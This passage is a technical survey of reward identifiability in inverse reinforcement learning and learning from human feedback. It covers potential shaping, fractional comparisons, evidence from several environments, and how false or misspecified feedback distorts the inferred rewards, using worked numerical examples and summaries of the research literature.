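In the two-room example, the potential is −0.4 in the left room and zero everywhere else, so the returns don't change. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward is also potential shaping, with a potential of $-c$ times the number of steps left.

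Near-optimal demonstrations, near-worst demonstrations and comparisons with or without a margin all constrain differences between returns. Potential shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so it cancels out of these differences and cannot be identified from this feedback. It is limited only by the requirement that rewards stay between 0 and 1. Starting from version 1, for example, shaping can move any amount from −0.1 to 0.5 out of the reward for choosing the left room while keeping every reward in that range.

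Fractional comparisons are different. If every return rises by $c$, then

$$(J^{\pi^1} + c) - \alpha\,(J^{\pi^2} + c) = J^{\pi^1} - \alpha J^{\pi^2} + (1-\alpha)\,c .$$

When $\alpha$ is below 1, the shift doesn't cancel, so a fractional comparison can help identify it. For example, if B earns 0.4 less than A and exactly 60% of what A earns, then A must earn $0.4/(1-0.6) = 1$. Fractions can't identify anything else about shaping, because when the starting state has a potential of zero, shaping leaves every return unchanged, and therefore every fraction.

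### Counting the hidden directions

Suppose the feedback reveals every difference in return exactly. The two-room problem has six rewards and four possible returns, which have three independent differences. The rewards can therefore still vary in three independent directions without changing those differences, one for the potential of the start and one for the potential of each room. If fractional comparisons also fix the level of the returns, the learner knows all four returns, and two directions remain hidden.

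The same count works for a discounted problem with $S$ reachable states. Each state has one potential, so statements about differences leave $S$ hidden directions. Cao and colleagues found the same number for an expert whose random choices follow a known rule. Fractional comparisons also fix the potential of the starting state, which leaves $S-1$. A grid with 400 cells and five actions has 2,000 rewards, and fractional comparisons reduce the number of hidden directions from 400 to 399.

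Skalse and colleagues prove that essentially nothing else is hidden. Even a learner that sees the exact return of every possible run can't detect potential shaping that gives the starting states zero potential, or learn anything about rewards that no run can reach. If the learner knows only how often a judge with Bradley–Terry noise prefers each run to every other, the potential of the starting states is also hidden. If it has only a noiseless ranking of all gambles between runs, the scale of the rewards is hidden too. These results assume unlimited data, and real feedback leaves more ambiguity.

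Comparing parts of runs would avoid the problem. Skalse and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry choices between fragments of any length determine the reward of every possible transition. In the two-room example, the judge could compare choosing the left room with choosing the right one, and ignore what follows. Under version 1 the left room wins, 0.5 to 0.4, and under version 2 it loses, 0.1 to 0.4. But a person may not be able to ignore what follows. Someone who says the left room is better may be thinking about the cleaning that comes next.

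### Scale

Demonstrations with a tolerance of at least $t$ also cannot rule out nearly constant reward functions. If all rewards lie within $t/H$ of one another, no two returns differ by more than $t$, so the reward function satisfies the constraint from every such demonstration. For the robot with three routes and a tolerance of $t = 0.1$, these reward functions fill $3t^2 - 2t^3$, or 2.8%, of the cube. Adding more demonstrations with that tolerance cannot shrink the feasible set below this share.

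Any margin larger than $t$ excludes all of these nearly constant rewards. An "at most" fraction below 1 excludes those near a constant such as 0.5, but not all of those near zero, because the all-zero reward satisfies every fractional comparison.

Even together, true demonstrations, rankings and fractional comparisons cannot rule out scaled-down copies of the true reward function. If the true difference between two policies is $D$, the feasible differences therefore include everything from 0 to $D$, and even the minimax answer has a worst-case error of at least $|D|/2$. For routes A and B this minimum is 0.2, and the single statement "B earns exactly 60% of what A earns" is enough to reduce the worst-case error to that level.

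A margin can supply the reward's scale. Bradley–Terry noise can too, which is why Skalse and colleagues find noisy comparisons more informative than noiseless ones. To recover the scale from noise, the learner needs many repetitions of each comparison and the right model of the mistakes.

### Evidence from several environments

Potential shaping becomes visible when the environment changes. Suppose that in a second building, a robot that chooses the left room ends up in the right one half the time. The rewards are the same as before. Choosing left and then cleaning whichever room it reaches now earns

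- 0.5 + ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.8 under version 1;
- 0.1 + ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.6 under version 2.

Choosing right and cleaning still earns 0.7 under both versions. A planner with the wrong version would therefore choose the wrong room, even though the two versions were indistinguishable in the first building. One comparison of these policies in the second building is enough to tell the versions apart.

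Comparing two single runs also works there. Suppose the robot chooses left and cleans in both runs, but reaches the left room in one and the right room in the other. Under version 1, both runs earn 0.8. Under version 2, the run that reaches the left room earns 0.8 and the other earns 0.4.

The danger in a new environment is greater if rewards can also depend on where an action leads. Suppose an action is equally likely to lead to either of two places. Raising the reward for reaching the first and lowering the reward for reaching the second by the same amount doesn't change the action's average reward. But in a new environment where the action always leads to the first place, its reward is higher by that amount. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards are unbounded, this kind of ambiguity allows any expected reward for every action whose consequences have changed.

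#### What two environments leave hidden

*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that the true reward cannot be identified from two environments if one potential in the first and another in the second can turn it into the same shaped reward. A change to the reward stays hidden only if it counts as shaping in both environments.

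In the two buildings, this requires the left and right rooms to have equal potentials, so the number of hidden directions falls from three to two. One direction adds a constant to every first-step reward, and the other does the same for second-step rewards. Fractional comparisons fix the sum of the two constants, which leaves one hidden direction. More buildings wouldn't reveal anything else about the constants, because every run in every building has exactly one first step and one second step. For the same reason, the constants never affect a decision. In general, when rewards can differ between time steps, at least $H$ directions stay hidden given all statements about differences, and $H-1$ stay hidden even when fractional comparisons are added.

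Cao and colleagues prove that the policies of two experts can determine the reward up to an additive constant when the reward doesn't depend on the time step and future rewards are discounted. The proof assumes that the experts have the same reward function, follow the maximum-entropy model with a known temperature, and face different transitions or discount factors. Each expert's policy gives an expression for the reward with one unknown value per state, so setting the two expressions equal gives $SA$ equations in $2S$ unknowns. If the environments are different enough, these equations determine the reward up to the constant.

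Comparing the choices of two experts with different discount factors in the same environment can be enough to separate an action's immediate reward from the value of what it leads to, because the more patient expert gives more weight to the future.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn "different enough" into a test that a computer can run. Let $T^i_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$. The two experts identify the reward up to a constant exactly when

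$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_A} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_A} \end{pmatrix} = 2S-1 .$$

The rank is very sensitive to small errors in the transition probabilities, so they also give a condition for estimated transitions. Another result covers cases where the reward is still ambiguous but every reward that fits both experts leads to an optimal policy in a third environment.

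Rolland and colleagues prove that some rewards can't be identified from any number of experts when the problem includes a variable that the agent can't influence, such as the weather. If a person enjoys sunny days, the extra reward is the same whatever the robot does, so it never affects a choice. Fractional comparisons could reveal it in principle, because each one depends on how much total reward sunshine adds in its own environment, and that amount differs between a sunny place and a rainy one. However, the judge would need to count the enjoyment of sunshine when saying that one robot did half as well as another.

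#### Choosing the environments

The experts in these theorems reveal the scale of the reward through their randomness. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead let the learner choose the environments. They distinguish ambiguity in how a reward function is written, which they consider superficial, from ambiguity that further experiments can remove. A learner who can observe the agent in any environment needs on the order of $\log(d/\varepsilon)$ environments to identify a reward on $d$ states to within $\varepsilon$. Cao and colleagues describe this result as identifying rewards that depend only on the state, up to scale and a constant.

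Choices can be this informative because the learner can use standard gambles to run a binary search. Suppose route A is the best, C is the worst, and B is in between. The learner can build a door that leads to A with probability $p$ and to C otherwise. The expert prefers B to this door if B's value is more than a fraction $p$ of the way from C's to A's. Each choice halves the range where B's value could lie, so seven choices locate it to within 1% of the distance from C to A. The required number of environments grows only with the logarithm of $d$, so the learner must test many states at once in a single environment.

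Few learners can build whatever environment they like. For those that must choose from a limited selection, Amin and Singh give a greedy algorithm that repeatedly picks the environment that most shrinks the set of possible rewards.

A single environment is sometimes enough to identify the reward if the reward is known not to change over time. At the last step, the expert has no later rewards to consider, so its choices show the immediate rewards. Its earlier choices show how it weighs immediate rewards against later ones. Cao and colleagues show that for a maximum-entropy expert in a deterministic environment, a horizon of $d+1$ steps is enough to identify the reward up to a constant if the agent can stay in the starting state and reach every other state within $d$ moves. The learner must know the expert's exact policy at every step.

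### Two standards of success

Much of this ambiguity is harmless for some questions and serious for others:

| Question | Does shaping matter? | Does scale matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy is best here? | No | No |
| How much better is one policy than another here? | No | Yes |
| What fraction of another policy's return does a policy earn here? | Only the overall shift | No |
| Which policy is best in a different environment? | Yes | No |
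| How much better is one policy than another in a different environment? | Yes | Yes |

Skalse and colleagues consider feedback sufficient for a question if every reward function that fits the feedback implies the same answer. This definition lets us compare types of feedback without choosing a loss function, but it is very strict. If the question is how much better A is than B, the feedback must narrow the feasible differences to a single number, which hardly any real set of statements could do.

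Lazzati and Metelli use a weaker standard, which requires at least one answer to have a loss of at most $\Delta$ under every feasible reward function. For a difference in return, this means half the width of the feasible range is at most $\Delta$.

The two standards can disagree even when the permitted loss is zero. If route A is known to be optimal, always taking it loses nothing under any feasible reward. But route B is also optimal under some of those rewards and not others, so the feedback doesn't determine the complete set of optimal routes.

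Lazzati and Metelli illustrate their standard with a general form of the earlier example, where the two candidate rewards are $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(1-\Delta, 1, 0)$, with $\Delta$ between 0 and 1. Route A is best under the first and route B under the second, so by the strict standard the feedback is insufficient for any $\Delta$ above zero. Yet always taking A loses at most $\Delta$ under either reward.

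A mixture does slightly better, as it did for $\Delta = 0.1$. Suppose the robot takes B with probability $q$ and A otherwise. (C earns nothing under either reward function, so there is no reason to take it.) Its suboptimality gaps are

$$1-(1-q) = q \quad\text{under } (1,0,0),$$

$$1-\big[(1-q)(1-\Delta)+q\big] = \Delta(1-q) \quad\text{under } (1-\Delta,1,0).$$

Raising $q$ increases the first gap and reduces the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

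$$q = \Delta(1-q), \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{\Delta}{1+\Delta} .$$

The worst-case loss is then also $\Delta/(1+\Delta)$. So neither the equal mixture that Lazzati and Metelli suggest nor the smallest worst-case loss they give, $\Delta$, is right in general:

| $\Delta$ | Worst loss, always A | Worst loss, equal mixture | Best probability of B | Worst loss, best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
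| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The equal mixture is best only when $\Delta = 1$. Neither mistake affects the argument for measuring the loss. When $\Delta$ is small, the learner can act almost optimally without knowing which reward function is true.

### Do different types of feedback complement each other?

Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources leaves less ambiguity than either one alone whenever each can distinguish some rewards that the other can't. They add that most of the sources they studied have similar kinds of ambiguity within a single environment. Likewise, near-optimal demonstrations, near-worst demonstrations and rankings all can't detect potential shaping or determine the reward's scale. Margins identify the scale, fractions identify the overall shift, and a second environment can reveal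 much of the rest.

#### Unlimited feedback and five queries

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares four types of feedback by the volume of reward functions that each type leaves possible. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the feedback contains no mistakes. With unlimited feedback, comparisons between any two runs leave a smaller volume than demonstrations, corrections of a robot's run, or emergency stops.

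This is nearly true by definition, because each of the other types compares a restricted set of runs, so a learner with every possible comparison already has everything they could add. The advantage is strict only if at least one true comparison doesn't follow from the other type of feedback, and the proofs assume this. In the three-route example, a perfect demonstration of A narrows the possible rewards to a third of the cube, and a full ranking narrows them to a sixth. Corrections would do as well as comparisons there, because all three routes start in the same place.

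The order changes when feedback is scarce. With five queries of each type on a small grid, demonstrations left the smallest volume and emergency stops the largest. One demonstration provides comparisons between the expert's choices and many alternatives, while each of the other types adds one inequality per query. But a demonstration may take a person much longer than a comparison, and the number of queries doesn't reflect that extra time.

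Larian and colleagues also prove that unlimited feedback in one environment can leave ambiguity that a second environment would remove. Their teaching algorithm therefore first picks the environments that add the most new constraints, then picks the feedback within them. They tested it on two families of 50 grids with ten held out, averaging over ten repetitions. In one family, the learned rewards led to optimal policies on the held-out grids with every type of feedback, and in the other the policies were nearly optimal. Picking feedback at random with the same budget gave worse results. With only demonstrations as feedback, the algorithm used about five environments on average.

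The teacher in these experiments knows the true reward function and how every training environment works. The results therefore show how little feedback can be enough when the teacher chooses it perfectly. Getting useful feedback from a person who can't write the reward down is harder.

#### Equal budgets in practice

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) trains one reward model on comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops together. Its Bayesian method estimates a probability distribution over rewards instead of a feasible set. In the main experiments, using all four types of feedback gave returns of 95 to 100 on three small grids, normalised so that 0 is a random policy and 100 is roughly optimal. But the experiments with all four types used 385 pieces of feedback on each grid, while those with comparisons alone used 64.

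A further experiment gave every combination the same total, 64 pieces of feedback in five environments and 256 in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. For each of the four single types, the six pairs and the full set, a search of 125 to 200 trials chose the training settings and how to divide the budget. The results were much less favourable to using everything:

| Environment | Best single type | Best pair | All four |
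|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff grid | 61.6 (ratings) | 99.1 (demonstrations and ratings) | 61.9 |
| Sparse grid | 70.0 (comparisons) | 88.2 (demonstrations and ratings) | 52.9 |
| Trap grid | 74.5 (comparisons) | 75.5 (comparisons and ratings) | 46.3 |
| Acrobot | 99.8 (ratings or stops) | 99.8 (demonstrations and stops) | 99.8 |
| CartPole | 100 (any) | 100 (five of the six pairs) | 100 |
| Lunar Lander | 115.7 (demonstrations) | 101.4 (demonstrations and ratings) | 112.4 |

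Baur and colleagues conclude that the feedback types complement each other even when budgets are equal. The two large gains from combining demonstrations with ratings support this, but many of the grid averages are uncertain by about ten points, and the table shows the best of six pairs, chosen after the results were known. Using all four types never clearly beat the best single type, so much of their combined advantage in the main experiments probably came from having more data. The search for how to divide the budget may also have worked poorly. Comparisons alone scored 74.5 on the trap grid, and the search could have given them almost the whole budget, yet the full combination scored only 46.3.

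They also measured the distance between the learned and true rewards on the three grids, ignoring differences due to potential shaping, positive scaling and added constants. On the trap grid, the full combination of feedback types came closest, with a distance of 0.478, compared with 0.577 for the best single type. Yet the policy trained on that reward was one of the worst. A learned reward can therefore be the closest to the true one, hidden directions aside, and still lead to poor decisions.

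## What happens when a stated bound or fraction is wrong?

The guarantees assume that the true reward function satisfies every statement. If a false statement removes the true reward function from the feasible set, the learner still gets a range and a worst-case error, but the true value may fall outside the range and the actual error may exceed the stated worst case.

Suppose the learner knows that route A is within 0.1 of the best. Someone then demonstrates route B, which is actually 0.4 below the best, and states a tolerance for it.

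| Stated tolerance for B | Range of $r_A - r_B$ | Answer | Reported worst error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 0.4 (correct) | −0.1 to 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | −0.1 to 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 1 | −0.1 to 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

If the tolerance is too high, the learner learns little, but the actual error stays within the reported error. The actual errors in the last two rows are small only because the midpoint happens to fall near the truth. A tolerance that is too low gives the smallest reported errors and the largest actual ones.

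Lazzati and Metelli describe this as a choice between models of the same recording. Assuming a driver is "optimal" instead of "within $t$ of optimal" reduces the error the learner can measure, but may add misspecification error, which it can't measure. They accept the stricter assumption if it seems realistic enough. If no realistic assumption makes the measurable error small enough, they conclude that the question can't be answered from the recording alone.

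### A false fraction

Now keep the demonstrations of A and C, each with a tolerance of 0.1, and add two claims:

- B earns at most 30% of what A earns, which is false, because the true figure is 60%;
- A beats C by at least 0.8, which is true, because the real difference is 0.9.

C can't be worth less than 0, so A is worth at least 0.8. A's lead over B is at least 70% of A's value, so it is at least 0.56. The lead can be as large as 1, under the rewards (1, 0, 0). The learner therefore estimates the lead as 0.78 and reports a worst-case error of 0.22, but the true lead is 0.4 and the actual error is 0.38.

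Without the false claim, the range would have been −0.1 to 1, with an answer of 0.45 and a reported error of 0.55. The false claim cut the reported error by more than half and raised the actual error from 0.05 to 0.38.

The guarantee can hold even when the judge's claim is false. If the judge says "at most a fraction $\alpha$", with $\alpha$ below 1, the lead ranges from $0.8(1-\alpha)$ to 1, which includes the true value of 0.4 whenever $\alpha$ is at least 0.5. For example, the claim "at most 55%" is false and rules out the true reward function, but other reward functions with the true difference between A and B remain.

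The Lagrange multiplier of the 30% claim is 1 at the lower end of the range. Because the problem is convex, loosening the claim by any amount $e$ lowers that end by at most $e$. For the lead to be as small as 0.4, the claim would have to be off by at least 0.16, and a person can judge whether a mistake of that size is plausible. The claim is actually off by 0.3, since B is worth 0.6 and the claim allows 0.3.

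### Contradictory fractions

One might expect contradictory statements to leave no reward functions at all, which would at least alert the learner. Fractions often don't do this. Suppose one judge says that B earns at least 50% of what A earns, and another says at most 40%. Then

$$0.5\,r_A \le r_B \le 0.4\,r_A .$$

Since rewards can't be negative, this is possible only if $r_A = r_B = 0$. The feasible set isn't empty, and the difference between A and B is 0 everywhere in it, so the learner reports an error of zero when the actual error is 0.4.

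In a longer task, a policy's return can be zero only if every action it ever takes has zero reward. Two contradictory fractions about a pair of policies therefore set the reward to zero for every action that either policy ever takes. If those policies explore widely, this could set nearly the whole reward function to zero.

False demonstrations, rankings and fractional comparisons can never empty the feasible set, because the all-zero reward always satisfies them. Adding a margin can empty it. If A beats C by at least 0.8, then A can't be worth 0, and no reward satisfies all three statements. The learner then knows that something is wrong. The false statement is the 40% claim, but the learner can't identify it, because dropping any one of the three makes the other two consistent.

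A learner without a margin can compute $\xi$, the largest amount by which some reward function satisfies every statement at once. Slater's condition uses this quantity. For the two contradictory fractions, $\xi$ is zero, so the guarantees for Rob-ReL don't apply. But a correct "exactly 60%" also gives zero, and checking $\xi$ doesn't catch the false 30% claim. Together with the demonstrations and the margin, that claim allows $\xi = 0.1$, the most the tolerances permit.

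### Where the numbers could come from

If nobody knows the tolerances, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with mild values and lowering them gradually, while monitoring performance on validation data and the penalties for violated constraints. They name the lack of a more principled method as a limitation. The penalties are a weak warning of a wrong tolerance, because constant rewards never violate these constraints. The penalties rise only if another part of the training objective pulls the learner away from constant rewards. Validation is more informative, but it needs some independent measure of good behaviour. A tolerance chosen because the results looked good may still be wrong, so the guarantees don't cover it.

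#### Estimating expertise

Another option is to estimate how good each demonstrator is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) models each person with a bias, which distorts the reward they pursue, and a precision $\beta$, which controls how consistently they pursue it. The method estimates the biases, the precisions and the true reward jointly by maximum likelihood, and gives more precise demonstrators more influence.

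A precision $\beta$ can be converted into a tolerance. Over $H$ steps with $A$ actions, an unbiased maximum-entropy demonstrator gets a bonus for randomness of at most $H\log A/\beta$. The demonstrator can't give up more return than that, so this bound is a valid tolerance. For the three routes and $\beta = 10$, the tolerance is about 0.11.

Bias makes the true reward hard to identify. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true reward maximises the likelihood, but not uniquely. Suppose someone chooses A over B 60% of the time. With a precision of 1, a true lead of 0.4 for A with no bias and a true lead of −0.2 with a bias of 0.6 towards A fit this equally well. Adding demonstrators doesn't help if they share a bias, because the likelihood depends only on the sum of the reward and each person's bias.

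The split between reward and bias may then depend on the optimiser's starting point and step sizes. In the published gradients, the step for the shared reward is the sum of the steps for the individual biases. If everything starts at zero and all step sizes are equal, half of a single demonstrator's apparent preference is attributed to the reward and half to bias. With many demonstrators, nearly all of what their preferences have in common is attributed to the reward.

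*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a related 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann, that there are always degenerate solutions when a learner infers the reward and the model of behaviour from the same data and prefers the simplest combination.

#### Changing skill and missing information

A single number per person also assumes that the person's skill doesn't change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for modelling or learning human suboptimality treat the policy as fixed over time. If a driver's shortfall drops from 0.5 to 0.1 with practice, a tolerance of 0.1 holds for the later runs. But if half the recordings were made before the practice and half after, the average shortfall is 0.3, which exceeds that tolerance.

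Missing information can have a similar effect. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) note that a clinician's decisions can look poor because the dataset omits something the clinician saw. Their method finds the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the decisions look optimal. In the robot example, suppose route A is blocked on 40% of days and the demonstrator, who can see this, takes B on those days. The demonstrator's policy is optimal, but a learner that assumes A is always open calculates that it falls 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 short of the best under the true reward. The bound "within 0.1 of the best" therefore rules out the true reward.

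#### Numerical judgements

Fractions have to come from someone's judgement and are likely to be noisy, as the slider answers in the study by Wilde and colleagues were. They also depend on where the judge puts zero. Repeating the questions averages out random noise but doesn't correct a misplaced zero. If a judge treats a reward of 0.2 as zero, B's 0.6 out of 1 becomes 0.4 out of 0.8, and the judge will say "50%" every time instead of "60%".

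### Remedies and their costs

Replacing "at most 30%" with "at most 60%" makes the false claim true but raises the reported error from 0.22 to 0.34. The increase is modest here, but it grows with the number of statements because they all have to be true at once. If 20 statements each have an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 36%. If errors are normally distributed, raising that chance to 95% requires widening each range from about two standard deviations on either side to about three.

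To allow for one false statement, the learner can solve the problem repeatedly, leaving out a different statement each time, and report a range that covers all the results. With the two demonstrations, the false fraction and the margin, this gives −0.1 to 1, the same range as without the fraction. This method is safe, but it keeps the benefit of a statement only when others support the same conclusion.

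A learner can allow violations but penalise them, as Kim and colleagues do when they use neural networks. If the learner minimises the sum of squared violations of the two contradictory fractions and the margin of 0.8, the resulting rewards are about (0.80, 0.36, 0). These put B at 45% of A, halfway between the two judges' fractions. A's lead over B is 0.44, close to the true 0.4.

However, a penalty helps only when a false statement conflicts with the other information. The false 30% claim was consistent with everything else, so its penalty would be zero and the learner would keep the wrong range. Squared penalties can also lead the learner to violate true statements when it is maximising something else at the same time, because a small violation adds very little penalty. If the objective gains 1 per unit of violation and the penalty weight is 10, the learner violates the constraint by 0.05,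 half of a 0.1 tolerance.

Lazzati and colleagues treat compatibility as a matter of degree, where a smaller suboptimality gap means a reward fits a demonstration better. A learner could similarly report how its answer depends on the tolerance. It would state that A leads B by at most $t$, where $t$ is the tolerance for B, and let the reader choose $t$. This avoids false precision but doesn't give a single answer.

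When statements are treated as constraints, the most extreme judge determines the answer. A probabilistic model can average the judges instead. If nine judges' estimates scatter independently around 60% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, their average has a standard deviation of about 3 points. Averaging this way requires a model of how people make mistakes, and that model can be wrong too. Under the maximum-entropy model, for example, a few bad demonstrators outweighed a good one.

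### Wrong assumptions about behaviour

In the experiments in *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming that people were noisily rational harmed reward learning much more than the differences between types of irrationality did. For example, suppose a short-sighted person in a grid notices only the nearer of two rewards and walks towards it. A learner that assumes the person saw both will conclude that the nearer reward can't be much smaller than the other, although the person never compared them.

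In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study how large such errors can get. They measure the distance between reward functions, ignoring differences due to potential shaping and scale. The distance is 0 when two rewards rank all policies identically and reaches its maximum of 1 when the rankings are opposite. They prove that for any behavioural model that varies continuously with the reward, including the maximum-entropy model, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can produce a distance close to 1 between the inferred rewards.

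Two people with weak, opposite preferences can have almost identical policies. With $\beta = 1$, someone who values A 0.01 more than B chooses A 50.25% of the time, and someone who values B 0.01 more than A chooses it 49.75% of the time. A learner that confuses these two people ranks A and B in the wrong order, but its error about the difference in reward is only 0.02. How much the mistake matters depends on whether the question is about the ranking or the size of the difference.

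A second theorem shows that if the learner's discount factor differs at all from the person's, the standard models can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 in any environment where actions affect what happens next. This is because reward shaping that doesn't affect behavior under one discount factor leaves a remainder under another. With factors of 0.9 and 0.91, a potential of 100 on a state leaves 0.01 × 100 = 1 unit of reward for entering it, which can outweigh the true reward.

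This argument works only if the potentials are very large. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the learner's discount factor is 0.9, the shaping potential can't exceed 10, so the remainder is at most 0.1 per step. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward.

A wrong temperature is harmless by their measure because it only rescales the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about transfer to new environments, provided the rescaled reward stays within the allowed size. But a wrong temperature distorts estimates of differences. If a person's $\beta$ is 2 and the learner assumes 1, the learner estimates A's lead of 0.4 as 0.8.

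Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also construct tiny errors in the model that cause large errors in the reward, but only by altering the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset. They then assume that the log-probability of each action curves downwards in the reward parameters $\theta$ at a rate of at least $c$. Under that assumption,

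$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, D ,$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the estimate, $\theta^*$ is the truth, and $D$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's true policy and the one the model predicts under the true reward.

For example, suppose a person chooses A over B 60% of the time, but the learner's model is slightly biased towards B and predicts 55% under the true reward. Then $D$ is about 0.005 and $c$ is about 0.18, so the error in A's lead is at most 0.24, and the actual error is about 0.20. In experiments with simulated and human data, Hong and colleagues also found that small errors in the model didn't lead to large errors in the reward.

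The two results are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify a single reward. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real cases. If the data leave reward shaping unresolved, the likelihood is flat in some directions, so $c$ is zero and the bound is infinite. The optimistic bound is therefore most useful after other evidence, such as data from a second environment, has removed the ambiguity.

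Stating a tolerance requires no model of how a demonstrator makes mistakes, but whether the tolerance is correct still depends on the discount factor. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 immediately and nothing afterwards, or 0.1 at every step forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, both are worth 1, so taking the immediate reward is optimal. With 0.91, taking it falls 0.11 short of optimal, which makes a stated tolerance of 0.1 false. With 0.99, it falls 9 short.
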